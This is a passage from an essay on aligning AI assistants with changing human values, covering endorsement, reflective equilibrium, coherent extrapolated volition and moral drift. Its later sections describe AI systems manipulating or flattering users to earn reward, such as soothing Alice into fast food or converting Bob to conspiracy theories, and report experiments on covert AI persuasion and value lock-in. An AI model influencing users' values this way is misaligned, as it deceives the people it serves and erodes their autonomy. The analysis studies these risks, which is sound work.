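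Laukkonen and colleagues come closer to a list of needs when they suggest anchors that organisations could choose: bodily and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and belonging to a moral community. They add that some cultures reject even these. This is a problem for the anchors' legitimacy, but it does not show that people in those cultures can do without safety. The group also proposes using changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of long-term flourishing. This may be useful, but Chen and colleagues surveyed each student only once, so their results cannot show that a rise this week predicts a better life in ten years. A system could also make users feel competent by praising poor work.

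The proposal therefore fixes a set of safety limits and a rule about who decides, but not what flourishing consists of. This avoids most of the paternalism in a target based on needs, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. If the women in Andhra Pradesh had defined flourishing before anyone told them about clean water, they might not have included it. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's longer-term good, but leave the question open.

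They also imagine a market in which a parent could buy a package of values for homeschooling from an educational charity. The parent would then define flourishing for a child who had no part in the choice. Communities could likewise set rules for their own systems, and the proposal relies on groups being free to leave and build an alternative. Adults can sometimes do that, but a ten-year-old cannot. She would still need someone to teach her to read, even if her parents' idea of flourishing left it out.

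## Endorsed values and legitimate change

Aligning an assistant to human needs does not determine how it should handle most requests, because people also want help with weddings, careers and quarrels. Developers could handle these requests by having the assistant follow its users' values as they change. But addiction, exhaustion and pressure from others also change what people want, and this assistant would follow those changes too. A more careful version would follow only endorsed values, which people accept on reflection, and only changes that come about legitimately. Defenders of this version have to explain what counts as reflection, and which judgment to follow when a person's earlier and later judgments conflict.

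### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of endorsement, first published in 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette (a first-order desire) may also want to stop wanting cigarettes (a second-order desire). In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) describes how people can observe their own feelings as if from a distance, then approve or disapprove of them.

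Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, the willing addict is glad of his craving and would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on.

An assistant aligned with revealed preferences would treat the three men alike because they all take the drug. An assistant aligned with endorsed values would help the unwilling addict stay away from it, but would have no endorsement to follow in the wanton's case. The willing addict is harder to deal with because he approves of taking the drug. According to a Pomona College page on the example, Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, since he would crave the drug whatever he thought about craving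 it. His approval could even be an effect of the addiction, for instance if he came to approve only after hating his habit for five years.

Critics also ask why a second-order desire should overrule a first-order one. Suppose the unwilling addict learned his disapproval from a harsh father and wishes he could be rid of it. He then has a third-order desire, and nothing prevents a fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment. He later held that it is enough to be satisfied with one's motives, meaning that one feels no restlessness or resistance. But people can stop resisting because they are worn out, so endorsement can adapt to bad circumstances just as preferences can.

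### Reflective equilibrium

Someone who examines one desire at a time may still end up with views that contradict each other. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, proposed a method for examining views together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. People start from their considered judgements, which are those they make when they are informed and calm and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other, and continue until their principles and judgements agree.

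In 1950 Frank might have believed that an employer should judge people by their work and also that his gay colleague should lose his job. The principle that nobody should be dismissed for private conduct that harms no one explains the first belief but conflicts with the second. Frank could change his mind about his colleague or add an exception to the principle. In a narrow equilibrium he would only make his existing views consistent, and might well add the exception. In a wide equilibrium he would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and the relevant facts, including whether gay employees endanger anyone. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process, but an assistant could help Frank get further.

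Rawls also suggested setting aside judgements that people make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason to keep them. A man with far-right commitments may feel some attraction to equality without being sure of it, and if he discards that thought at the start, he loses something that might have corrected his other views. Likewise, an assistant that recorded only Frank's confident opinions would miss his unease about the letter.

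Religious conversion tests the method differently. Martin, another hypothetical user, grew up without religion and joins a strict church at forty. He could not have reached his new views just by making his old ones more consistent. The philosopher Michael DePaul defends a radical version of reflective equilibrium that allows for such conversions, and most defenders of the method let later judgements override earlier ones. An assistant that followed them would not treat Martin's conversion as a mistake merely because it broke with his past. But it also could not treat the consistency of his new beliefs as proof of careful thought, because someone who adopts a complete doctrine in a weekend may have fewer contradictions than someone who has thought about religion for years.

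### Before and after

Some experiences change the standards by which a person would judge them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences, and becoming a parent is a standard example. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) summarises Paul's view that people cannot fully anticipate how such an experience will change them, including what they will value afterwards. Ruth's granddaughter, who is wondering whether to adopt a child, can read about sleepless nights and the cost of childcare, but she cannot know in advance what it will be like to love the child or how much her career will matter to her once she does. If she would rather stay childless now but would later be glad she had adopted, an assistant that follows endorsed values has to choose which of the two endorsements to follow.

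Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person in this position as a collective of selves with different values. He wrote a book on the idea after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child himself. In the book he combines the selves' ratings in a weighted average, and past, present and future selves can have different weights. With only a present and a future self, the formula is

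value of a life = (1 − w) × present self's rating + w × future self's rating

where w is the weight on the future self who would live that life. Suppose the granddaughter now rates a childless life 8 out of 10 and life as a parent 4, and that after adopting she would rate life as a parent 9. If she does not adopt, her values stay the same, so the childless life scores 8 whatever the weights. Adopting scores 4 + 5w, which is 6.5 with equal weights. She should adopt only if w is above 0.8.

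This result depends on leaving the mother she would have become out of the childless life's score, since that woman never exists if she stays childless. If the calculation includes that woman's rating, and she would rate a childless life 3, that life scores 8 − 5w and adopting scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. The calculation assumes that both selves rate on the same scale, but they may mean different things by an 8. The granddaughter's opinion about the right weights may also change once she has a child. The formula makes the disagreement between her selves precise, but an assistant cannot use it to decide which of them to favour.

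Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, is more interested in how people move from one set of values to another. In *Can We Change Values?*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, she distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. She is glad, for example, that square dancing exists but has no desire to do it. People can work to close this gap, a process Callard calls aspiration. Someone who suspects that poetry has more to offer than he can yet appreciate may read it for months because of what Callard, quoted by Ammann, calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

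If Callard is right, the assistant does not always have to choose between a person's present and later selves. The granddaughter could spend weekends looking after a friend's children to find out whether she could come to love family life. She would endorse the attempt now and might endorse the result later. But many changes begin without aspiration, as when a woman takes in her orphaned nephew because there is nobody else. Cult recruits may also aspire to what they are promised as sincerely as a student aspires to appreciate poetry.

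### Reflection or noise in kidney decisions

An assistant has to know that a person's values have changed before it can judge whether the change is legitimate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) show in *Moral Change or Noise?* how hard this is even over a few days. They asked people which of two imaginary kidney patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes.

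Each session had 60 such choices. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. Participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. The analysis covers only the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

Keswani and colleagues measured the stability of each person's answers to each repeated case:

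response stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times they saw the case

Someone who saw a case six times and chose patient A five times has a stability of 5 ÷ 6, or .83, and departed from their usual answer 17 percent of the time. The average departure rate ranged from about 6 to 20 percent and was higher for cases that involved more trade-offs. A rate of 20 percent is worse than it sounds, because even someone who flipped a coin for all six answers would depart from their usual answer only about 34 percent of the time. Whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one.

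A person's answers can stay the same while her reasons change, so the researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a model to each person's 60 answers in each session, of the form

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum of [weight × (A's feature − B's feature)]

A weight shows how much a feature matters to the person. The researchers then used the models from two sessions to predict that person's choice in 10,000 random cases, and calculated how often the predictions agreed. Model stability is this agreement corrected for chance, much as Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two coders. If the two models agree on 80 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 50 percent, model stability is (.80 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50), or .60. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −.12). When the researchers split the participants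 at the median on both measures, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one.

The weights also show why someone can change her answer without changing her values. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.1 to each extra year of life and 0.5 to each dependent child. If patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, and B has two more children, the difference between their scores is 1 − 1 = 0, so she has an even chance of choosing either patient. She may well pick A on Monday and B on Thursday while caring exactly as much about years and children on both days. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable in cases closer to such a tie.

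Changes in the fitted weights are ambiguous too. The people with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the whole description. Their recorded choices would look the same either way, but an AI system should learn from their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Some of the apparent change could also come from the method. Sixty inconsistent answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two models of an unchanged person would differ somewhat.

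Waiting longer would only partly help. The sociologists' test of settled dispositions and active updating can separate lasting changes from passing ones, but a bad habit can last, and someone can drop a view she had reached by careful thought. A designer needs to know why people changed their answers, and Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting their reasons as well as their choices. An assistant could show the woman her two conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. This would be better than only counting choices, although people sometimes invent reasons afterwards.

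Models trained on individual people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, errors also rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. But the participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients. Doctors who allocate real kidneys may be steadier, and values may change in larger and clearer ways over years than over days.

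### What makes a change legitimate

Ammann distinguishes three ways in which values change. Someone can replace a value, as when a new belief about the moral importance of animals leads her to stop eating meat. She can add one, such as compassion. Or she can refine one, as when she comes to think that honesty forbids not only lying but also misleading people with true statements. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on which value resulted. Ammann's main test is how far the person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it.

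Designers can ask whether Martin had good information about what he was joining, whether anyone manipulated him, whether he could have turned back, and whether he endorses the change now. An advantage of this approach is that they do not have to decide whether his religion is true.

Manipulation is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction undermine people's control over their own lives, but theories differ on what separates them from ordinary influences. Nobody chooses their parents or first language, and everyone's standards for judging later influences come partly from childhood, so the difference cannot be that ordinary influences are chosen. A more promising test is whether an influence would still work on someone who understood how it worked. A sound argument usually would, but a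 recruit who learned that a group keeps newcomers awake because tired people are easier to convince would probably leave.

Later endorsement is not a sufficient test of legitimate change on its own, although it lets the person decide. Two versions of Martin's conversion show why. In the first, he visits the church for a year, reads its critics, talks it over with his sister and then joins. In the second, members take him to a remote farmhouse, keep him from sleeping, take his phone and teach him that any doubt is a temptation to resist. Five years later, both Martins call joining the church the best decision of their lives. Each wants the desires he has, and each has brought his principles and judgements into agreement. An assistant that checked only whether Martin endorses his values would approve of both conversions, and it would be more confident the more thorough the indoctrination was.

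Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* discusses the same difficulty for theories of free action. A manipulated person might know the relevant facts, respond to reasons and endorse his own desires, and so meet every standard condition for acting freely. Garnett argues that we need the concept of another kind of freedom, which he calls social autonomy, to explain what is wrong with indoctrination.

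The table applies the four questions to both conversions and to two earlier cases.

| Change | Good information beforehand | No manipulation | Could turn back | Endorsed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin joins after a year of visits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Martin joins after the farmhouse | No | No | No | Yes |
| The granddaughter adopts a child | In part | Yes | Only before the adoption | Probably |
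| The addict comes to approve of his habit | Perhaps | Perhaps | With great difficulty | Yes |

Adoption does poorly on the information and reversal tests, yet few people would call a mother's love for her child an illegitimate change. A designer therefore cannot require every change to pass every test. Irreversible changes may call for more care beforehand, such as time to think and conversations with people who regret the choice as well as those who don't. In the addict's case, perhaps nobody deceived or pressured him, so checking only for a manipulator would miss what the drug had done.

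Later endorsement is still useful evidence if the process was otherwise sound. Later rejection is usually more informative, because indoctrination is meant to produce approval. If Martin leaves the church and says its members broke him down, he is saying so despite their efforts. Even then, the assistant should find out whether someone else later pressured him to leave.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

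People reflect briefly, with limited information, and stop when they are tired. Their extrapolated values are the ones they would hold if they knew more, thought better and had longer to reflect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed these values as the target for an AI system far more capable than people.

The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A follows his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. In a harder example, Fred decides to murder a man named Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.

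Yudkowsky applies the idea to all of humanity. The system would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act where these wishes agree. He gives three reasons to trust a prediction less: a person's predicted wishes could turn out in several ways ("spread"), contradict one another ("muddle"), or be hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). If the results were too chaotic, the system should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

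Yudkowsky first proposed rules for agreement under which a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The rules would also require more agreement for the system to bring something about than to prevent it. Before finishing the paper, he decided that these rules might not belong in the starting design because they could make it too hard for people to replace that design with a better one.

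Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the proposal for extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets, so it is not meant for a household assistant. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict badly and like to meddle. If Ruth has heard the case for a walk-in shower and still says no, a friend should accept that.

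The argument for the proposal can be set out as follows:

1. People want some things only because they are misinformed, reason badly or act on impulses they reject.
2. Helping people means serving what they would want without these mistakes.
3. Every generation, including the designers', probably has serious moral mistakes that it cannot see.
4. Designers who fix a list of values risk making these mistakes permanent.
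5. A sufficiently capable AI could predict what people would want without their mistakes.
6. On enough important questions, these corrected wishes would agree.
7. Therefore, the AI should act on the corrected wishes that agree.

Fred's boxes make the first two premises convincing for mistakes of fact. The premises are less convincing when Ruth would rather make her own mistakes than have someone correct them, although a good prediction would include that wish. Predictions of what people would want are harder to check than other forecasts because the corrected people never exist, so nobody can compare the predictions with them.

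The claim that people's corrected wishes would agree is the most disputed. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement, such as that many quarrels rest on different beliefs about facts, which better information would settle. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. But two people can know the same facts and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for equality. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, and says the system should then stop rather than force an answer.

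People could also agree on something terrible, which would be worse than disagreeing. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 percent of people would remain selfish however far the system extrapolated their values. They might support a rule that let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He rejects a built-in bill of rights as a safeguard because he expects he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He relies instead on a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. This protects people from a monstrous result without letting the programmers choose the outcome, but it places great trust in one person.

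The result of reflection may also depend on where it starts and the order it follows. Suppose a woman accepts each principle she meets unless it conflicts with one she already holds. She hears that people may leave their property to whomever they like, and that no child should start life far richer than others. She will keep whichever principle she hears first and reject the other, and either outcome is stable. Rawls acknowledged that one person might have more than one reflective equilibrium. Expertise does not clearly prevent these order effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements even after they had reflected.

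A defender can reply that the system should try many orders and act only on what nearly all of them produce. In Yudkowsky's terms, the woman's views on inheritance have a large spread, so the system should leave the question open. This is a good reply, but the more orders and starting points the system includes, the less their results will have in common. Arbital suggests that nearly all extrapolated people would object to being turned into paperclips. If they agreed only on survival, health and freedom from torture, the target would be close to a list of needs and would give little guidance on anything else.

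Whoever builds the system must also decide what "knew more" means, how far to extrapolate, and whether to include infants and people with dementia. Yudkowsky admits that these choices could have enormous effects. He would limit the programmers' influence by allowing them no more than about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, far less than they would have if they wrote the values directly. But this figure leaves out the influence they have in deciding which three designs to try.

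The Last Judge raises the same problem in another form, because judges' values are shaped by their own time. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000, and expects that interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. If a broad-minded judge in 1950 had seen Ruth's great-granddaughter marry another woman, the judge might have rejected that future.

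### Moral progress and drift

Interracial marriage is also a good example of why designers might not want to freeze today's values. If engineers in any earlier century had made the values of their time permanent, they would have preserved practices that most people now condemn, and the present generation is very unlikely to be the first without serious errors. Yudkowsky suggests that people in the future may be appalled that we kept chimpanzees in cages, or even that we sent children to school.

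In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning pushes people to correct such errors. Someone justifying his conduct to his neighbours must give reasons they could accept, not just say that it benefits him. Those reasons often apply just as well to strangers. Singer thinks they also apply to animals, because animals can suffer.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people have come to include more of humanity in their moral concern, and count the abolition of slavery among the major examples. But they think this depends on favourable conditions. In their account, people evolved to be wary of outsiders where disease, scarcity or attack made strangers dangerous, and can be far more inclusive where life is secure. Progress can therefore reverse if conditions worsen, or if leaders persuade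 people that outsiders threaten them. This gives designers reason not to freeze today's values, but also not to let a system follow whatever its users come to believe during a period of fear.

Sceptics reply that much of what looks like progress may be drift, meaning change that corrects no errors. People judge the past by their present values, so past values tend to look worse the more they differ. Suppose a society's opinion on some question moves one step to the left or right at random in each generation. The typical distance between today's opinion and the opinion n generations ago is √n steps, so opinion sixteen generations ago was typically four steps away. People in any generation would typically think that their distant ancestors were further from the truth than their grandparents, and might conclude that opinion had been moving towards the truth, even though every step was random.

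The random model shows that agreement with present values cannot be the test of progress, but some moral changes have features that drift would not explain. People may have given up a false belief, removed an inconsistency in their views, or begun to listen to those whom the old norm harmed. The change in attitudes to homosexuality has all three features. The Senate's claim that gay employees were a danger was false, many people already believed that private conduct was nobody else's business, and gay people became able to describe openly what the old norm had done to them. Someone in 1950 could have understood these reasons, even if few people would have accepted them.

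The growing tolerance of listening to music on headphones in public has no such support and hardly needs any. An assistant can follow it as it would any other fashion. If people became more accepting of parents who beat their children, an assistant should not follow that change just because it was recent and popular. The children would have had little say in it, and beatings would hurt them as much as before.

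## When an AI changes the values it is meant to follow

An assistant that follows its users' values as they change may be causing some of those changes. It talks to users every day, chooses which facts to mention and helps them decide what to do. If its developers reward it for satisfying people, it can succeed by giving them what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

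*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging them to keep to a diet, so it soothes hers. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. By her new standards, the assistant has served her well, but the Alice who made the first request would probably say it had manipulated her.

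### Whose values should count

Researchers usually model an AI system's task as a series of steps. At each step the system acts and receives a reward, a number that represents how good the result was. The same function determines the reward at every step. Carroll and colleagues propose a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has a separate reward function for each state of mind a person could be in and lets the system's actions change that state of mind. An action can then score well under the person's current reward function and badly under one she could have later, so designers have to choose which scores to count.

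In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. Suppose each step takes a day. Bob initially gives 10 points to a day when the system does nothing and −100 to a day of conspiracy theories. Once converted, he gives −100 to a day of nothing and 100 to a day of conspiracy theories. The table shows the total scores for a system that does the same thing every day.

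| Values used to score each day | Nothing, 2 days | Conspiracy theories, 2 days | Nothing, 10 days | Conspiracy theories, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial values | 20 | −200 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's values on that day | 20 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's final values | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system should leave Bob alone according to his initial values, but convert him at once according to his final values. Under his current values, the best choice depends on how long the system has. Converting him loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each later day, so it is worthwhile only if the system has at least three days.

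Developers already use methods that resemble each of these standards. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time rely on users' current values, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on human feedback is closer to using final values, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may have flattered or misled them. A developer who learned someone's preferences once and trained a system to keep satisfying them would be using initial values.

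Initial values give the most appealing answer for Bob only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept showing him conspiracy theories and would have converted him back if he lost interest. Serving initial values can also change a person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who dislikes being one, and then keeps encouraging him.

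Designers could try to prevent manipulation by having the system plan only a short way ahead. This rules out any influence that takes longer, but the system will also ignore slow damage. Misleading headlines, for example, get a website more clicks today but make readers trust it less later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose scores to count and find that each either allows harmful influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Their own most cautious rule lets the system act only if every self the person could become would be at least as happy with the result as with inaction. In Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

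Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her next time too. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the system convert Bob. No rule that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently, because the scores leave out how the change came about, including whether it depended on false beliefs.

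Changing the scores would not solve the problem. If −100 points understates how much Bob dreads his first day as a conspiracy theorist, he could give that day −10,000 instead, and converting him would take much longer to produce a net gain. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in the same way to make sure he stayed converted, and neither would have a reason to stop making the scores more extreme.

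### How well AI persuades people

These examples depend on an AI system being able to change what people want. Two large experiments from 2026 measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and humans changed people's views of British policies in written conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional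 canvassers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were roughly as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Someone who changes her mind after 37 claims she had no time to check may feel that she has responded to reasons, but she might have changed it just as much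 if many of the claims had been false.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Sociologists find a similar pattern in long-running surveys, where people's answers tend to return to a settled baseline. But an assistant that talks to someone every day could repeat its arguments before their effect wore off.

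Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest had an ordinary version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

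The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points. The covert argument would have changed it by about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

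One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people with the covert version never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Rarity does not explain everything, though, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject saw the covert arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but did not change their opinions any more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. Users with the covert version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

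These results are reassuring about a company that secretly adds one political instruction to its chatbot, but less so about an assistant that someone uses for forty years. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained to avoid making people suspicious, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. An assistant trained to please could agree with its user about almost anything, so its effect would not depend on one subject coming up. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Those whose chatbot was instructed to be positive about social media became more favourable towards it by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

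People can also change their opinion about a policy without changing their basic values. An AI might persuade Ruth to support a basic income by convincing her that it would keep children out of poverty, which she already cared about. Neither experiment measured how important people considered values such as security or benevolence. Changes in attitudes seem to have a small effect on values over time, so an AI that shifted enough opinions might eventually shift values too. These experiments cannot show whether it would, but researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different assistants and giving them Schwartz's questionnaire every year for a decade.

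### A model of users, assistants and a changing society

An assistant could also affect people's values without trying to persuade them, by continuing to act on views they expressed years ago. Suppose Ruth told her assistant in 1950 that a wife should not work, and it planned her weeks accordingly until 1965. She might have changed her mind sooner without it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), describes this effect mathematically. Its model represents a user's values (V), the assistant's picture of those values (M), and the environment (E), meaning the values that would currently serve the user best in her society. Each is a position on many scales, and E drifts as society changes.

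At every step, the user moves some of the way towards the environment, because she learns from experience which values work. She also moves some of the way towards the assistant's picture of her, because she relies on the assistant and it influences her. Meanwhile the assistant updates its picture to match her. Leaving out friends and random variation, the equations are

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

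change in M = λ × (V − M)

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is the user's learning rate and λ is the assistant's learning rate. If the environment drifts by the same amount v in the same direction at every step, all three eventually move at the same speed, with constant gaps between them:

user's lag behind the environment = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

assistant's lag behind the environment = v × (α + λ + w) ÷ (λ × w)

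The researchers' standard settings are 0.1 for the assistant's influence, 0.1 for its learning rate and 0.05 for the user's learning rate. The assistant closes a tenth of the gap between itself and the user at each step, so it keeps pace with her only when it is 10 steps' drift behind. It then pulls her back by a tenth of that gap, which is one step's drift. To keep up with society, she therefore has to move toward it by two steps' drift at each step, one to match society's drift and one to cancel the assistant's pull. She closes only a twentieth of her distance from society at each step, so she keeps pace only when she is 40 steps' drift behind. Without the assistant's influence, she would be 20 steps' drift behind.

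If the assistant learned faster, with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, her lag would fall to 24 steps' drift. Reducing the assistant's influence to 0.001, with the other settings unchanged, would cut her lag to 20.2 steps' drift, hardly more than without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues chose their settings for a simulation rather than measuring them, so the model can show how a lag would arise but not how large it would be for real users.

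In the model, users rely on the assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate. A user's values and the assistant's picture of them can therefore stay close, and she can keep relying on it, while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse, because a user who cannot tell that the picture is out of date has no reason to use the assistant less.

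The effect can also slow a whole society down, since people's values help shape their institutions. In an extension of the model, the environment moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside forces such as new technology push it along. The speed at which society changes is then

speed = outside push ÷ [1 + (κ ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)]

If κ is 0.05 and the other settings are standard, society changes at a third of the speed that the outside forces alone would produce. Without the assistants' influence, it would change at half that speed.

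### What an anchor costs

In the basic model, every lag is proportional to the drift v, so an anchor causes no lag on a dimension where the environment is not moving, however strongly the assistant holds on to the past. Ruth's assistant could have kept its 1950 picture of how much she wanted her children to be safe without holding her back, because that wish was not changing. Keeping its 1950 picture of her views on divorce or paid work would have held her back considerably.

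However, this result applies to an assistant that takes its picture of the user's values from her own past. Developers often give an assistant values they have chosen, and these can pull users away from the values that suit their society even if nothing drifts. Tomašev and colleagues model this in another extension, where the assistant's picture moves towards both the user's values and a fixed set chosen by the developers. If it moves towards each at a rate of 0.1 and the other settings are unchanged, the user ends up halfway between the developers' values and the ones that suit her society. A fixed set of values avoids this pull only if it matches the values that suit her society from the start.

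The model is also built on the assumption that it is good for people to fit their environment. It measures how well someone is doing by how close their values are to the ones that bring success in their society, and in an unjust society those may be unjust values. Consider a Virginian who freed the people he had enslaved after 1782, when the state made this easier, and who opposed slavery for the rest of his life. As opinion around him turned back in favour of slavery, the gap between his values and his environment would have grown. His opposition would count as a failure to adapt in the model, and an assistant that helped him accept slavery would have raised his score.

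Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish helpful drift from harmful drift, and that a stronger attachment to past values might protect people when a society erodes human rights. If many Virginians had used assistants that remembered their views from 1782, the double slowdown might have been good.

The same problem affects the remedy they propose, an assistant that weakens its influence whenever its user is far from the environment and restores it once the user has caught up. This would help someone adjust to a harmless new custom, but it would also have withdrawn support for the Virginian's convictions just when his neighbours were pressing him hardest. Developers would also have to estimate that distance using a substitute, such as what most people around the user believe.

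The model assumes that people move towards E by learning from how society treats them, and society rewards the values it already favours, whether or not they are right. Redefining E as the values people ought to have would make falling behind E a real loss, but it would fit this assumption only if those happened to be the values society rewards.

### Value lock-in

Many people use the same AI models, and developers train new versions partly on what those people say, so opinions can pass from users to a model and back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop could lead to value lock-in, in which some beliefs or values become dominant and the alternatives fade.

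In this loop, people count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she suspects children suffer when their mothers work. The developers train the next version on many conversations like hers, and it tells her the concern is common. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She then states her view more confidently, and the version after that learns from her again.

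Qiu and colleagues model a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own imperfect observations and also consults an AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 people, a trust slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold of 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At or below the threshold, the group eventually reaches the right answer.

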